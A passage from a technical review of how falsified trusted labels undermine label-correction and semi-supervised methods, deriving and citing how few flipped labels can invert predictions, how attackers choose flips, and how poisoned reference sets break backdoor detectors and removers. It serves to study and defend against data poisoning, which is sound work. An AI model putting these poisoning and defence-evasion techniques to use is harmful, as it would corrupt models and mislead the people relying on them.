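$$\hat C_{ab} = \frac{1}{|T_a|}\sum_{x \in T_a} \hat p(b \mid x),$$

where *T*ₐ is the set of trusted examples with the label *a*, and *p̂*(*b* | *x*) is the probability that the weak-label network gives to label *b*. The loss for an image *u* with weak label *z* is

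$$-\log \sum_a p_a(u)\, \hat C_{az},$$

where *p*ₐ(*u*) is the final network's probability that *u* belongs to class *a*.

Suppose 20 percent of trucks have the weak label "automobile", and the final network is certain that one of these mislabeled trucks is a truck. The ordinary training loss would be infinite. The corrected loss is only −log 0.2, or about 1.6, because the matrix gives each truck a 20 percent chance of being labeled "automobile". If the network is certain of "truck" for every truck, its corrected predictions exactly match the overall mix of weak labels, so training does not push it to learn the errors.

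The estimate assumes that, given the image, the weak label does not depend on the true class. This holds automatically if every image has only one possible correct class. The method averages the weak-label network's probabilities. When Hendrycks and colleagues counted only the network's top answers instead, they got a strongly biased matrix. If a labeller is right 80 percent of the time, the network's top answer for every truck may well be "truck", and the count then shows no errors.

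### Results with clean trusted labels

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels in several image and text datasets at eleven strengths, from no corruption to the maximum, and in effect averaged the test error over all of them. One type of corruption moved a share of each class's labels to a single other class. With this corruption on CIFAR-10 and 2,500 trusted images, the average error was 6.6 percent with Gold Loss Correction, 21.9 percent with Ren and colleagues' reweighting, 39.6 percent after training on the trusted images alone, and 53.3 percent without correction.

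The gain was much smaller when the weak labels came from a poorly trained classifier that was right only 40 percent of the time. With 500 trusted images, as in the CIFAR-10 example, Gold Loss Correction lowered the test error from 28.3 to 26.9 percent. With 5,000 it lowered the error from 25.9 to 19.2 percent.

On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 trusted images, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one reduced the average error by only 0.96 percentage points. The matrix estimated from clean trusted labels therefore worked nearly as well as the true one, even with about 25 labels per class. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test false trusted labels, so the effects below are derived from their formulas.

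### One false label among ten

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with ten trusted examples each, and a weak labeller that is right 80 percent of the time. If the weak-label network has learned this rate exactly, it gives every clear image a probability of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.2 for the other. Both rows of the matrix then show an error rate of 20 percent.

Now an attacker marks one class-A example as B. The B row averages eleven outputs, ten of which give A a probability of 0.2 and one of which gives it 0.8:

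$$\frac{10 \times 0.2 + 0.8}{11} \approx 0.255.$$

B's estimated error rate rises from 20 to about 25 percent. The A row, now an average of nine identical outputs, stays the same. With *n* trusted examples per class, the shift is 0.6/(*n* + 1), so with 50 per class one false label adds only 1.2 percentage points. Reaching the same 25 percent would take five trucks marked "automobile" among the 500 expert labels.

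The false label does not change how the final network classifies clear images. The network classifies an image as A when its weak-label probability of A is above a cutoff halfway between the two entries in the matrix's A column. With clean labels, those entries are 0.8 and 0.2, so the cutoff is 50 percent. The false label raises it to 52.7 percent, so only images with a probability between 50 and 52.7 percent switch from A to B.

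More flips in the same direction move the cutoff further. If the attacker marks five of the ten A examples as B, B's estimated error rate rises to 40 percent and the cutoff moves to 60 percent. An image with a weak-label probability of 55 percent for A then counts as B. Five random errors would probably include some in each direction, which would raise both error rates by similar amounts and leave the cutoff near 50 percent.

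To invert the classifier's predictions, the attacker has to swap labels between the classes. Each swap marks one A example as B and one B example as A, which adds six percentage points to both error rates.

| Swaps | False labels (of 20) | Estimated error rate in both rows | What the weak labels teach about clear images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | correct classes |
| 1 | 2 | 26% | correct classes |
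| 3 | 6 | 38% | correct classes |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | nothing |
| 6 | 12 | 56% | reversed classes |

The rows invert only after more than five swaps, when most of the trusted labels are false. False trusted labels also affect the final network directly, because it trains on them without the matrix, but they are few compared with the weak labels. Repeating the trusted examples during training, as Hendrycks and colleagues did on Clothing1M, can increase this effect.

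### A row that depends on one example

With one trusted example per class, each row of the matrix is the weak-label network's output for a single image. If the only example labelled B really shows A, the B row becomes a copy of the A row, and B's estimated error rate rises from 20 percent to 80. The corrected loss is then the same whatever the final network predicts, so it learns nothing from the weak labels. If both labels are false, the two rows are swapped and the network learns to label every A as B.

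An attacker who can only change labels would have to swap the two, because marking the only A example as B would leave class A with no trusted examples, and developers would notice that they could not compute its row of the error matrix. A swap keeps the number of examples in each class the same. It could also work in a large trusted set if some classes are so rare that the set contains only one example of each.

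### Random errors, and matrices that depend on the image

In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart to the five-swap threshold for random errors. They show that a validation set with false labels has the same best classifier as a clean one, as long as the correct label in each class is more common than any single wrong label. They use this to correct weak labels without a trusted set, by checking one part of the weak labels against another. The method reaches 95.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent random noise.

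This result, like Ghosh and Lan's, assumes random errors and a large enough sample, so it offers little protection to a class with only one trusted example.

Researchers use the same kind of matrix to correct for the mistakes of language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's two error rates from a small set of answers that humans have also graded. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the humans make mistakes, those rates measure agreement with the humans instead of correctness. A developer can correct for this by inverting a second matrix if the humans' errors are independent of the model's and the developer knows how often the humans err, but a developer will rarely know how often an attacker has given false grades.

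Gold Loss Correction applies one matrix to every image, which makes it hard for an attacker to single out fire engines. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021) treat this uniformity as a weakness because real labelling errors depend on the image. They train a second network to produce a corrected label from an image's features and weak label, adjusting it so that the main model does well on the trusted set. In one of their examples, Meta-Weight-Net failed to reduce the weight of a dog image labelled "automobile", while their method changed the label to "dog". Because these corrections depend on the image, a false trusted label should be able to change the labels of similar images, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

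Some newer methods estimate the matrix without experts. CANOLA, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, collects weak labels that match its own networks' predictions and treats them as clean. A network trained on this subset predicts the true class of every image, and CANOLA compares these predictions with all the weak labels to estimate the matrix. It removed about a quarter of the label errors on average. A falsified weak label can enter the clean subset, as it can with Xu and colleagues' automatically chosen trusted set.

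### How DUTI chooses its changes

*Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) presents DUTI ("Debugging Using Trusted Items"), a method designed to find systematic errors, which are hard to detect because the wrong labels agree with one another. Given a training set and a few trusted items, DUTI looks for new training labels that are as close as possible to the old ones. A model trained on the new labels must predict the trusted label of every trusted item and reproduce the new labels themselves.

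Solving this exactly would mean searching through a huge number of label combinations, so DUTI turns the conditions into penalties. For labels that are numbers, it minimizes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\delta}\quad & \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j\,\ell\big(\theta(\delta);\,x_j,\tilde y_j\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\theta(\delta);\,u_i,z_i+\delta_i\big) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|,\\
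\text{where}\quad & \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\theta;\,u_i,z_i+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here δᵢ is the change to weak label *z*ᵢ, and *c*ⱼ is an expert's confidence in trusted item *j*. The first term penalizes disagreement with the trusted items, the second penalizes disagreement with the new training labels, and the third, weighted by γ, penalizes label changes. The term λΩ(θ) keeps the model simple. For classification, DUTI uses the same approach but moves probability from the old label to other labels.

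This is a bilevel problem, because every choice of δ requires training a model. For kernel ridge regression, however, the training problem has an exact solution. This method predicts a number for a new example by combining the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the examples are. Let *K* be the matrix of similarities among the training examples, *K̃* the matrix of similarities between trusted and training examples, and *I* the identity matrix. The predictions are then *P*(*z* + δ) for the trusted items and *Q*(*z* + δ) for the training examples, with

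$$P = \tilde K (K+N\lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad Q = K (K+N\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Neither matrix depends on the labels, so the inner training problem disappears:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j\big(\tilde y_j-[P(z+\delta)]_j\big)^2+\frac{1}{N}\big\lVert (z+\delta)-Q(z+\delta)\big\rVert^2+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|.$$

This is a weighted lasso problem, a standard convex problem that computers solve efficiently. The penalty on the absolute size of the changes favours solutions that leave most labels unchanged.

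The formula also shows how one trusted label can affect many weak ones. Suppose a trusted item has the false label −1, the model predicts +1 for it, and each nearby training label has a weight of 0.05 in that prediction. Changing one of those labels from +1 to −1 lowers the prediction by 0.1, so DUTI needs 20 such changes to lower it to −1.

DUTI starts with a γ just small enough to allow some changes, then halves it repeatedly. It stops when it has flagged more labels than the expert has agreed to check, and ranks the labels by how early it flagged them.

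### Two trusted students and a biased hiring record

Zhang, Zhu and Wright illustrate DUTI with students from Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels. Each student has a score from 0 to 1 for magical heritage and another for education, and the label records whether the Ministry of Magic hired the student. A fair ministry would hire everyone with an education score above 0.5. The actual hiring record is biased against well-educated students from non-magical families, and a classifier trained on it learns the bias.

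Two more students, labelled by the fair rule, serve as the trusted items. They are too few to teach a classifier the rule, but their labels contradict the record. Limited to 12 labels, DUTI flagged unfair rejections. Two simpler methods, one based on influence functions and the other on the nearest trusted item, also flagged students whom the ministry had rightly rejected.

A simplified version shows what false trusted labels would do. The record contains 12 well-educated students from non-magical families, all unfairly rejected, and 20 poorly educated ones, all fairly rejected. The trusted set has one student from each group. If students within a group are identical and the classifier learns about each group separately, DUTI's two conditions force every label in a group to match the label of that group's trusted student.

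| Trusted label, well-educated student | Trusted label, poorly educated student | Labels that DUTI changes |
|---|---|---|
| hired (true) | not hired (true) | 12 unfair rejections |
| not hired (false) | not hired (true) | none |
| hired (true) | hired (false) | 12 unfair and 20 fair rejections |
| not hired (false) | hired (false) | 20 fair rejections |

If both trusted labels are false, DUTI leaves the bias in place and recommends hiring 20 unqualified students. One false label is enough to hide the bias, because the biased classifier's predictions then match both trusted labels and DUTI has nothing to fix.

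This table is derived, but Zhang, Zhu and Wright measured how widely a few correct trusted items can affect the results. In a regression test, they inverted one peak of a wave, which gave 24 of 100 training points the wrong value. Three trusted points near one side of the peak led DUTI to flag errors throughout it. The objective does not depend on whether the trusted values are true, so false ones could probably affect a similar number of points.

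The trusted items also have to be ones that reveal the bias. Two students with the highest heritage score, one educated and one not, would have correct labels but would not reveal it. An attacker who chooses which items experts verify could therefore keep an error from being corrected without falsifying anything.

### Confidence scores

An expert who doubts a trusted label can give it a low confidence *c*ⱼ, and a confidence of zero removes it from the objective. Suppose two identical applicants have opposite trusted labels, +1 and −1. If both labels have equal confidence, the best-fitting prediction is 0. If the +1 label has a confidence of 100 and the −1 label has a confidence of 10, the best fit is (100 − 10)/110, or about 0.82.

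The confidence scores help only if someone suspects the false label, and they offer no protection if the person who supplies that label also sets its score. Zhang, Zhu and Wright set every score to 100 in their experiments, which treats all trusted items as equally reliable and gives them far more influence than the training labels. In one experiment, the objective gave each of 40 trusted loan applicants a weight of 100/40 and each of 340 training applicants a weight of 1/340. An error on one trusted applicant therefore added as much to the objective as equal errors on 850 training applicants, 2.5 times the number in the training set.

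### Sending the proposed changes to an expert

DUTI can send the labels it flags to an expert, who decides whether they are wrong, instead of changing them itself. In the simplified hiring record, an expert would find that the 20 fair rejections were correct and leave them unchanged. All 20 students would resemble one trusted student, so the expert could also discover that this student's label is false.

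When experts find no real errors among the flagged labels, Zhang, Zhu and Wright advise them to look for other causes. The model may be too simple to fit the true pattern, the trusted items may lie where there is little training data, or the model may have overfitted noisy labels. They do not list a false trusted label, which would also cause correct labels to be flagged.

An expert can reject a bad change but cannot review one that DUTI never proposed. If the false trusted label agrees with an existing error, DUTI's list of suggestions is empty or contains only other errors. A false label can also fill the list with correct labels and use up the expert's time before the real errors appear. In a test with 400 handwritten digits, 133 of them mislabelled, DUTI corrected more than half of the errors within 200 suggestions, and each false alarm caused by an attacker would take up one of those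 suggestions.

Reviewers also tend to accept suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures presented as AI output. The workers caught most typing errors but only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, when they had to enter a correction for each one they rejected. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Although the workers were not experts, a DUTI reviewer does similar work and may find a false correction plausible if they don't apply the rules carefully.

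Reviewed suggestions can then become trusted labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotes from community conversations, some with suggestions from a language model. Participants often adopted the suggestions on this subjective task, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Using these labels as the reference raised the model's measured performance. Similarly, if DUTI's reviewers add approved corrections to the trusted set, those corrections could appear to confirm a false label already in it.

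How much a proposed class sways annotators depends on the images. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to classify objects with and without a proposed class. The proposal clearly swayed them on everyday photographs from Pascal VOC but had little or no effect on street scenes from KITTI. This comparison suggests that, as a precaution, the expert in DUTI should label flagged items without seeing the old or the proposed label.

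### Comparing the leverage

The two methods respond differently in the fire-engine example. The crowd labelled 600 fire engines "truck" and 400 "automobile", and the only trusted fire engine has the false label "automobile". Suppose there are 50 trusted trucks and 50 trusted automobiles, and the weak labeller is right 80 percent of the time in each class.

Under Gold Loss Correction, the false label moves the cutoff for "truck" from about 50 to 50.4 percent. Fire engines have a weak-label probability of 60 percent for "truck", so the final network still classifies them correctly. To get them misclassified through the matrix, the attacker would have to falsify more than half of the trusted truck labels, which would also change how the network classifies borderline images throughout the two classes.

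DUTI's exact conditions require every image identical to a trusted one to take its label, so the trusted fire engine's false label overwrites the 600 correct crowd labels. If all 1,000 crowd labels had been correct, it would overwrite all of them, whereas reweighting would only ignore them. The practical version of DUTI might change fewer labels, depending on γ and the confidence scores. It also handles only a few thousand training examples, so it could not process all of CIFAR-10.

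DUTI thus lets a false label affect one region more strongly, but it produces a list of changes that an expert can inspect. Gold Loss Correction spreads the effect of a false label thinly over a whole class and produces no such list, because it rewrites no individual labels. Developers could instead inspect the outputs that make up each row before averaging them. In the example with ten trusted examples per class, the false example has a probability of 0.8 for A, while ten others have 0.2. This comparison isn't possible when a row has only one example.

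No experiment described here falsified trusted labels for either method, so the comparison comes from their formulas. The closest measurement is of how many training labels must change to reverse one prediction, which is similar to what DUTI computes when a single trusted item contradicts the model. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) estimated this number for logistic regression in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. It averaged 67 of 21,120 labels for loan applications, 49 of 9,632 for hate speech and 139 of 6,920 for film reviews. When they changed the selected labels and retrained, the prediction reversed for 49 percent of the loan applications they tested, about 87 percent of the hate-speech examples and about 72 percent of the film reviews. They warn that someone could use the method to overturn correct decisions by deliberately mislabelling training data. If the expert approved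 DUTI's changes, an attacker might cause relabelling on that scale by falsifying a single trusted label.

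## Label propagation, where two flipped labels out of fifty were enough

Label propagation is a form of semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It spreads the known labels to similar examples until every example has one. Unlike reweighting, Gold Loss Correction and DUTI, it has no weak labels, but the known labels play the same role as a trusted set. Researchers have searched for the label flips that most damage this method and measured the results.

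### How the labels spread

The method treats every example as a point in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to their similarity, $S_{ij} = \exp(-\gamma\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2)$. The setting γ determines how fast similarity falls with distance. With two classes, the known labels are +1 and −1. The method holds them fixed and chooses the other values $\hat y$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,(\hat y_i - \hat y_j)^2 .$$

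The sum is large when similar examples have different values. At the minimum, the value of each unlabelled example is the average of all the other values, weighted by similarity, and its sign gives the predicted class. The solution has a closed form:

$$\hat y_u = K y_l, \qquad K = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}.$$

Here $y_l$ contains the known labels and $\hat y_u$ contains the predictions. $S_{uu}$ contains the similarities among unlabelled examples, and $S_{ul}$ contains those between unlabelled and labelled examples. $D_{uu}$ is a diagonal matrix of each unlabelled example's total similarity to all other examples.

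The matrix *K* depends only on the inputs, so flipping a label doesn't change it. Its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to one, so every prediction is a weighted average of the known labels. Column *j* contains the weight of label *j* in the prediction for each unlabelled example. Flipping that label from +1 to −1 lowers prediction *i* by 2*K*ᵢⱼ, and a label with more than half the weight in a row determines that example's class by itself. With 50 known labels and 26,000 examples, the average column sums to 519, so the average label has as much total weight as 519 whole predictions.

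### Six images and one flip

Let truck be +1 and automobile −1. A fire engine *P* and an ordinary truck *Q* are labelled "truck", and a car *R* is labelled "automobile". The unlabelled images are two more fire engines, *u* and *v*, and another ordinary truck, *w*. The similarities are 0.8 between *P* and *u*, 0.8 between *u* and *v*, 0.2 between *v* and *R*, 0.4 between *Q* and *w*, and 0.2 between *w* and *R*. All others are zero.

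Each unlabelled value is a weighted average of its neighbours' values:

$$u = \frac{P+v}{2}, \qquad v = 0.8u + 0.2R, \qquad w = \frac{2Q+R}{3}.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *u* = (5*P* + *R*)/6, and then *v* = (2*P* + *R*)/3. The coefficients are the entries of *K*.

| Image | Share from *P* | Share from *Q* | Share from *R* | Prediction | After flipping *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
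| *u* (fire engine) | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.67 | −1 |
| *v* (fire engine) | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | −1 |
| *w* (truck) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Column total | 3/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | | |

Flipping *P* alone causes both fire engines to be classified as automobiles, although *v* has no direct similarity to *P* and is affected only through *u*. Flipping *Q* would change only the class of *w*. Flipping *R* would change no class, even though its column total is larger than *Q*'s, because it would raise predictions that are already positive. Total leverage is therefore only a rough guide to how many errors a flip causes.

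### The attacker's problem

*A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) formulates this attack as an optimization problem. Label propagation has a closed-form solution, so the attacker can test each change without retraining a model, and the usual bilevel problem reduces to a single level.

In regression, where labels are numbers, the attacker adds to them a vector δ whose length can't exceed a budget. An attacker who doesn't know the true answers can treat the current predictions as correct and maximize the length of *K*δ. The best δ points in the direction that *K* stretches most and uses the whole budget. The problem is harder if the attacker knows the true answers, but Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that still finds the global optimum.

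In classification, the attacker flips at most *k* labels to give as many predictions as possible the wrong sign. Finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard, as in other label-flipping attacks. A computer can check all 1,225 pairs among fifty labels, but larger values of *k* require an approximate search. Liu and colleagues compare two such searches.

Greedy search flips whichever label raises the error most, keeps that flip and repeats, so it can miss flips that work only in combination. Suppose labels A, B and C each contribute a third of the prediction for ten images, while label D alone determines the predictions for four other images and label E alone for three more. With two flips, greedy search picks D and E and causes seven errors. Flipping A and B would cause ten, but flipping either one alone has no effect because the other two labels in the group are still correct and form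 a majority.

The probabilistic search gives each label a probability of being flipped and replaces the abrupt sign function with a smooth curve so that gradients can guide the search. It adjusts all the probabilities together, then flips the *k* labels most likely to be flipped. On rcv1, a collection of news texts, it did better than greedy search when more flips were allowed.

### Two flips, three flips or thirty

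The best-known result concerns the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. Liu and colleagues report in their summary that when 50 of 50,000 examples have labels, flipping two of those labels raises the error to about 50 percent. In their experiments, which use 26,014 examples, three flips lower accuracy from 98.46 to 50 percent, so the safest reading is that it takes two or three flips. The size of the dataset is also uncertain, because a later study of the same two digits lists 13,007 training images, exactly half as many.

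The poisoned model's 50 percent error rate, which Liu and colleagues compare to random guessing, could also come from labeling every image "7", because the two digits are about equally common. A few false labels would have this effect if they spread to the whole cluster of 1s.

Having more known labels made the attack harder, but by very different amounts on different datasets. With 1,000 known labels, raising the error to about 50 percent took five flips on the digits and around 30 on rcv1. Five flips is 0.5 percent of the labels, and only two or three more than the attack needed on the digits with 50 labels. On cadata, a regression dataset with outputs scaled to between 0 and 1, label changes with a total length of 3, compared with about 37 for the labels themselves, raised the typical error from 0.2 to 0.3.

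These results depend on choosing the flips well. When Liu and colleagues flipped random labels, or those of the examples with the strongest links, accuracy fell little. They also assumed an attacker who knows all the inputs, the true classes and the victim's value of γ, but the attack needs less information. Without the true classes, the greedy attacker chose the same flips on both classification datasets, except when limited to a single flip on rcv1. On cadata, an attacker who guessed a γ eight times too small still raised the error to 0.218, compared with 0.223 for the correct value. Hiding the true classes or γ is therefore weak protection if the attacker has the inputs.

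### A cheaper way to rank labels

Franci, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, avoid the search. For each unlabelled example, they compare the direct influence of the labelled examples linked to it. A labelled example that accounts for more than half of that influence is the "major influencer". Its "major influence range" is the number of unlabelled examples it influences in this way, and the attacker flips the labels of the *k* labelled examples with the largest ranges.

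The measure does not count influence that passes through other unlabelled examples. Among the six images, *P*, *Q* and *R* each have a range of one, because *R* is the only labelled image with a direct link to *v*. The range therefore does not show that flipping *P* does the most damage. On real data, Franci and colleagues compared the ranking by range with the ranking by measured damage. The rank correlation was about 0.95 on MNIST, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only about 0.42 on photographs of cats and ships from CIFAR-10 and 0.47 to 0.56 on rcv1.

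They then poisoned between 5 and 20 percent of the known labels. The table shows the share of unlabelled examples that label propagation misclassified when 5 percent of all examples had labels, or 650 labels for MNIST, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,012 for rcv1.

| False labels among the known ones | MNIST (1s and 7s) | CIFAR-10 (cats and ships) | rcv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.3% | 19.1% | 11.7% |
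| 5% | 16.2% | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| 20% | 44.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% |

Franci and colleagues also ran Liu and colleagues' two searches, using the original code. Their own attack did more damage in all of these cases and was 2 to 74 times as fast.

Franci and colleagues' tests on MNIST cast doubt on how general the two-flip result is. In those tests, Liu and colleagues' greedy search raised the error only to 3.0 percent, however many labels it was allowed to flip, and their probabilistic search reached 19.5 percent with a fifth of the 650 labels flipped. Liu and colleagues reported about 50 percent error from five flips among 1,000 labels. They tuned γ and used the closed-form solution for label propagation, whereas Franci and colleagues used a software library's default settings and stopped after at most 30 rounds of spreading. These differences probably explain much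 of the gap, because labels may not reach a whole cluster in 30 rounds. Franci and colleagues also never labelled fewer than 5 percent of the examples, whereas the two-flip result came from 50 labels among 26,014 examples, or 0.2 percent.

Developers often train another model on the propagated labels, and that model can have a lower error rate than the labels themselves. With a quarter of the MNIST images labelled and 5 percent of those labels false, propagation mislabelled 17.5 percent of the remaining images, but a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) trained on the result misclassified only 1.6 percent of new images. With 20 percent of the known labels false, propagation mislabelled 48.9 percent and the random forest misclassified 33.7 percent.

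### Relabelling in order of influence

A defender can use the same ranking to decide which labels to check first. Franci and colleagues had the attacker falsify the most influential 10 percent of the known labels, then corrected the top third of these. With a quarter of the examples labelled, the correction had these effects on the error of label propagation:

| Dataset | Before the attack | After the attack | After relabelling | Share of the added error removed |
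|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 29.9% | 17.1% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.3% | 35.7% | 23.8% | 65% |
| rcv1 | 6.9% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 49% |

Spending the same effort on labelling new examples removed less than a tenth of the added error in each case.

This is close to a best case for the defender. The attacker and defender used the same ranking, so every label the defender checked was false. An attacker who expects such a check could skip the top of the list and flip the labels just below it. Franci and colleagues did not test this. They also assumed that relabelling always gives the right answer, which requires someone other than the compromised labeller to do it.

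The ranking depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so an attacker can't alter it by flipping labels. Developers can compute it before any expert starts work and ask two people to label the most influential images independently.

### Later results with graph neural networks

More recent work on falsified labels in semi-supervised training mostly concerns graph neural networks. These models classify the points of a network, such as research papers linked by citations, by repeatedly combining each point's features with those of its neighbours. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* exploits the mathematical similarity between these models and label propagation.

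*Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs under Label Poisoning Attacks* identifies five common flaws in how researchers tested early attacks, and finds that in some settings the best attacks did no better than flipping labels at random. *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) then introduced attacks up to about 8 percent stronger than the previous best.

In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) tested one of these newer attacks on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 medical papers in three classes, with 60 training labels. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 79.4 to 73.5 percent when 5 percent of the labels (three of the 60) were false. Accuracy was 48.2 percent with 20 percent false labels and 35.2 percent with 30 percent. Three false labels in 60 reduced accuracy by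 about six percentage points, compared with nearly fifty for two in 50, which is a slightly lower proportion.

Those figures show what one attack achieved, and a better attack might do more. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculated the true worst case for very wide networks on small graphs. For a two-class citation network with ten known labels per class, they computed how many test predictions an attacker could change with a single set of flips. For a standard graph neural network, one flip could change 14 percent of the predictions, two flips 44 percent and three flips 53 percent. The damage then levelled off for a while, for reasons they could not fully explain. For a network that ignored the citation links, one flip could change 34 percent, so the links can protect against a very small attack as well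 as spread it.

Label propagation can also be part of a defence. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the known labels into groups, train one model per group and let the models vote. A false label can change only one vote, so a prediction with a large enough majority is provably safe. But each group has very few labels, which makes the models less accurate. On the citation network Cora-ML, splitting the labels into 80 groups lowered accuracy to about 40 percent, compared with 79 percent for a single model. Gosch and colleagues brought accuracy back to around 80 percent by first spreading the labels within each group and then adding the models' most confident predictions.

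### What weak labels change

Label propagation turns a similarity-weighted sum of trusted labels directly into the predicted label. The early phase of reweighting also depends on such a sum, so checking the most influential trusted labels first should help there too, although they would have to be ranked using the correction method's own formula.

The damage measured for label propagation does not carry over directly to correcting weak labels, where every example already has a label. The other labels limit the harm from a false one, whereas the unlabelled examples in label propagation contain nothing that contradicts it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20 percent of the training labels on MNIST lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about seven percentage points and a random forest's by less than one. The comparison is loose,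 because Liu and colleagues searched for especially harmful flips in their attack on label propagation.

In the six-image example, correct weak labels can counteract the poisoning. Suppose a crowd worker has correctly labelled the fire engines *u* and *v* as trucks. To include these weak labels, one can add η(*û* − 1)² + η(*v̂* − 1)² to the quantity that label propagation minimizes, where *û* and *v̂* are the predictions and η sets how much the weak labels count. With *P* still falsely labelled "automobile" and η = 0.8, equal to the strongest similarity in the graph, the predictions become 0.13 for *u* and 0.39 for *v*, so both fire engines are again classified as trucks. Below η = 0.6, *u* is still classified as an automobile.

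Weak labels help only where they are correct. If the crowd worker had also called *u* an automobile, the prediction for *u* would fall to −0.65, and the prediction for *v* would remain "truck" by only 0.04. The correction method also matters, because in a region with a single trusted label, reweighting and DUTI may discard or overwrite the correct weak labels that could have exposed a false trusted one.

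## Measured failures when the reference data are contaminated

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five defences against data poisoning, including Meta-Weight-Net, which turns each example's loss into a weight. This is a closer test of weak-label correction than label propagation is, because these defences also have a large, unreliable training set.

### Five defences, five contaminated sets

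The other four defences address backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and usually relabels them, so that the trained model predicts one target class whenever the trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues used BadNets, a standard backdoor attack.

A frequency-based detector searches the training data for images with triggers. MNTD detects whether a trained network contains a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU are meant to remove backdoors from a network. All four rely on a small set of images that the defender believes are clean, but in the test, that set included poisoned images.

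| Defence | Task | Trusted set | Bad examples in it | Measure | No defence or guessing | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | find poisoned images | 100 (CIFAR-10) | 1 | poisoned images caught | 50% | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | recognize networks with backdoors | 1,000 (MNIST) | 10 | AUC | 50% | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | remove a backdoor | 1,000 (traffic signs) | 30 | attack success | 97.4% | 18.83% | 62.67% |
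| I-BAU | remove a backdoor | 1,000 (traffic signs) | 8 | attack success | 97.4% | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | train despite wrong labels | 100 (CIFAR-10) | 20 | accuracy | 69.99% | 91.18% | 81.84% |

AUC measures how well MNTD separates networks with backdoors from clean ones, and random guessing gives 50 percent. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class, so lower is better.

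A single poisoned image made the frequency detector perform worse than random guessing. A plausible reason is that all BadNets images carry the same trigger, so the detector learns from one of them in the trusted set to treat the trigger as normal. The two backdoor removers, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse, add a trigger to some of the trusted images and train the network further on them, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. According to Zeng and colleagues, a poisoned image in the trusted set reintroduces that link. Fewer poisoned images are enough to counteract I-BAU, they say, because it adds the trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does.

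According to the study's abstract, the performance of the five defences deteriorates dramatically when less than 1 percent of the points are poisoned. The table supports this only for I-BAU, at 0.8 percent. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at 1 percent, Neural Cleanse at 3 percent and Meta-Weight-Net at 20 percent. Han and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim for all five. Since the table gives only one level of contamination for each defence, it does not show the lowest level that causes damage.

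The 3.11 percent figure may not be typical either. In a later test, Zeng and colleagues drew trusted sets of 100 images at random from data in which 5 percent of the images were poisoned, so a typical set contained about five poisoned images. The frequency detector still caught 44.88 percent of the BadNets images, and between 0.23 and 53.42 percent for four other backdoor attacks. With a clean trusted set, it caught 89.27 percent of the BadNets images in this test and 99.95 percent in the earlier one, so the two tests evidently differed in other ways too. Contamination greatly reduced detection in both tests, but the number of poisoned examples alone does not predict by how much.

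### Meta-Weight-Net lost less than half of its benefit

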